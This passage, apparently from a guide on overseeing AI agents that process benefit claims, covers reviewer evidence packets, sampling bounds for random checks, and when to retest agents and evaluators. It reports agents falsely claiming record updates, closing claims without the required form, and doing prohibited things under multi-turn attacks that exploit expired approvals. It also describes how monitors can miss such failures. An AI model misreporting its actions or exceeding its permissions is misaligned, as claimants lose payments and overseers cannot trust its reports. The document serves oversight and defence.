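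The software then searches for other claims that the agent closed as "withdrawn" without a form before the office introduced the check. If it finds 40, a manager can approve one rule to reopen them all provisionally and pay the claimants what they missed. Reviewers then deal with the people who did want to withdraw. Developers also move the check so that the agent can't close a claim as withdrawn until the form exists.

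Having experts write rules that software can apply repeatedly may save more reviewing than any improvement to the ranking of cases. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) argues for using experts mainly to write test scenarios, audit rules and fallback policies. In its experiments, software applied such rules to 23,500 agent turns and found agents that claimed to have updated a record without calling the necessary tool. A deterministic check can confirm that kind of failure from the trace. The experiments didn't compare this use of experts' time with having the same people review cases, so the best way to divide their time between the two is unknown.

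### What the reviewer receives

Asif and colleagues give the reviewer a short packet instead of the whole record. It contains the user's objective, the relevant policy, the disputed part of the conversation, the agent's tool calls and their results, and the state of the environment before and after. The reviewer then fills in a form with a verdict, the evidence for it, a brief reason and a confidence level. The form separates technical failures from bad decisions by the agent, since the two need different repairs.

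The packet includes each judge's verdict and confidence, which the office should hide until the reviewer has recorded a first answer. The excerpt may also omit the cause of the failure. Asif and colleagues traced 16 unsafe conversations turn by turn. By the fourth turn, none of the agents had done anything prohibited, and half the failures came after the tenth. In one type of attack, the user relies on an earlier approval that has expired, so a reviewer who reads only the final request cannot tell that the approval is no longer valid. The packet should therefore link to the full trace.

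For the closed claim, the reviewer also needs to know:

- who is affected, including the landlord and the housing department
- which fact is missing and where the software has already looked
- what the software has contained and what it couldn't
- the deadline, and what happens if nobody answers
- the possible repairs and who may authorise each

The reviewer's decision must also take effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the action, from an effective gate, which connects the decision to whatever controls execution. If the reviewer rejects a closure but someone else must remember to reverse it, the claimant may still miss her payment. Roitman recommends logging each approval with its time, and deciding before any incident how to roll back an action and who will contact the people affected.

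### What the routing misses

At 10 a day, the random checks cover 300 cleared cases in 30 working days. Even if all 300 are clean, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. The audit clears a million cases in about 20 working days, so those could include about 10,000 violations, and the office could be closing hundreds of claims wrongly every day without having seen one.

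If reviewers miss one violation in five, the bound rises to about 1.2%. If they recognise only 13.6% of violations, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, it rises to 7.3%, or up to 73,000 violations in a million cleared cases. The checks therefore have to include evidence from outside the trace, such as a call to the claimant.

To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the office would need about 3,000 clean checks, which would take more than a year at 10 a day. It can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling some kinds of case more heavily. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example of 1,000 outputs, 20 of them defective. An ordinary sample of 100 would include about two of the 20, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Sampling the rare group more heavily gives a steadier estimate for that group, but the office must then weight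 each group by its real size to calculate an overall rate.

The office knows in advance which cleared cases reduce someone's payment, though not which ones are defective. Suppose 2,000 cases a day reduce a payment. About 12 of 300 ordinary random checks would fall on them, and 12 clean results are compatible with a violation rate of up to 22%. If eight of the ten daily checks go to this group instead, 240 clean results lower the bound to 1.2%. The bound for all the other cleared cases loosens to about 5%, but mistakes there do less damage.

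If a random check finds a violation, the office should look for others with the same cause before it returns to counting. One violation in 300 suggests a rate of about 0.3%, or more than 3,000 in a million, so correcting that one case would leave nearly all the harm in place. Complaints and appeals also provide evidence, but they show only the minimum number of violations, because many claimants won't know that the office made a mistake.

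### When to reset the thresholds

The cut-off in the ranking changes daily with the number of cases and reviewers, so nobody needs to set it. The audit's threshold for flagging a case should change only after a new test on labelled cases. The boundary of a mandatory class is a policy matter, and only the responsible manager should change it.

An agent should be tested again when its underlying model changes. In the experiments by Asif and colleagues, agents under attack did something prohibited in 2% of conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and in 58% with Mistral Large 3, with the same scenarios, policies and tools. Changing the model that performs the audit matters just as much. For one group of customer-support agents, Bousetouane reports a median score of 6.6 out of 10 from a large evaluator and 9.0 from a small one. If the office escalated agents that scored below 8, replacing the evaluator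 would have reversed the result without any change in the agents.

The test should run each case several times. Asif and colleagues found that agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3% of set-ups when each was run once, but failed at least once in 11% of the same set-ups when each was run ten times. A threshold based on a single run could therefore rest on an unusually good result.

The office should also test again when the benefit rules change, when new reviewers work at a different speed or with different accuracy, or when the share of flagged cases shifts without an obvious reason. Until the new results are in, it can keep the old threshold for low-risk work and have people check more of the cleared cases that reduce payments. If random checks reveal a serious kind of mistake that the audit regularly clears, the agent should stop taking the kind of action in which it occurs until the audit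 can detect it.
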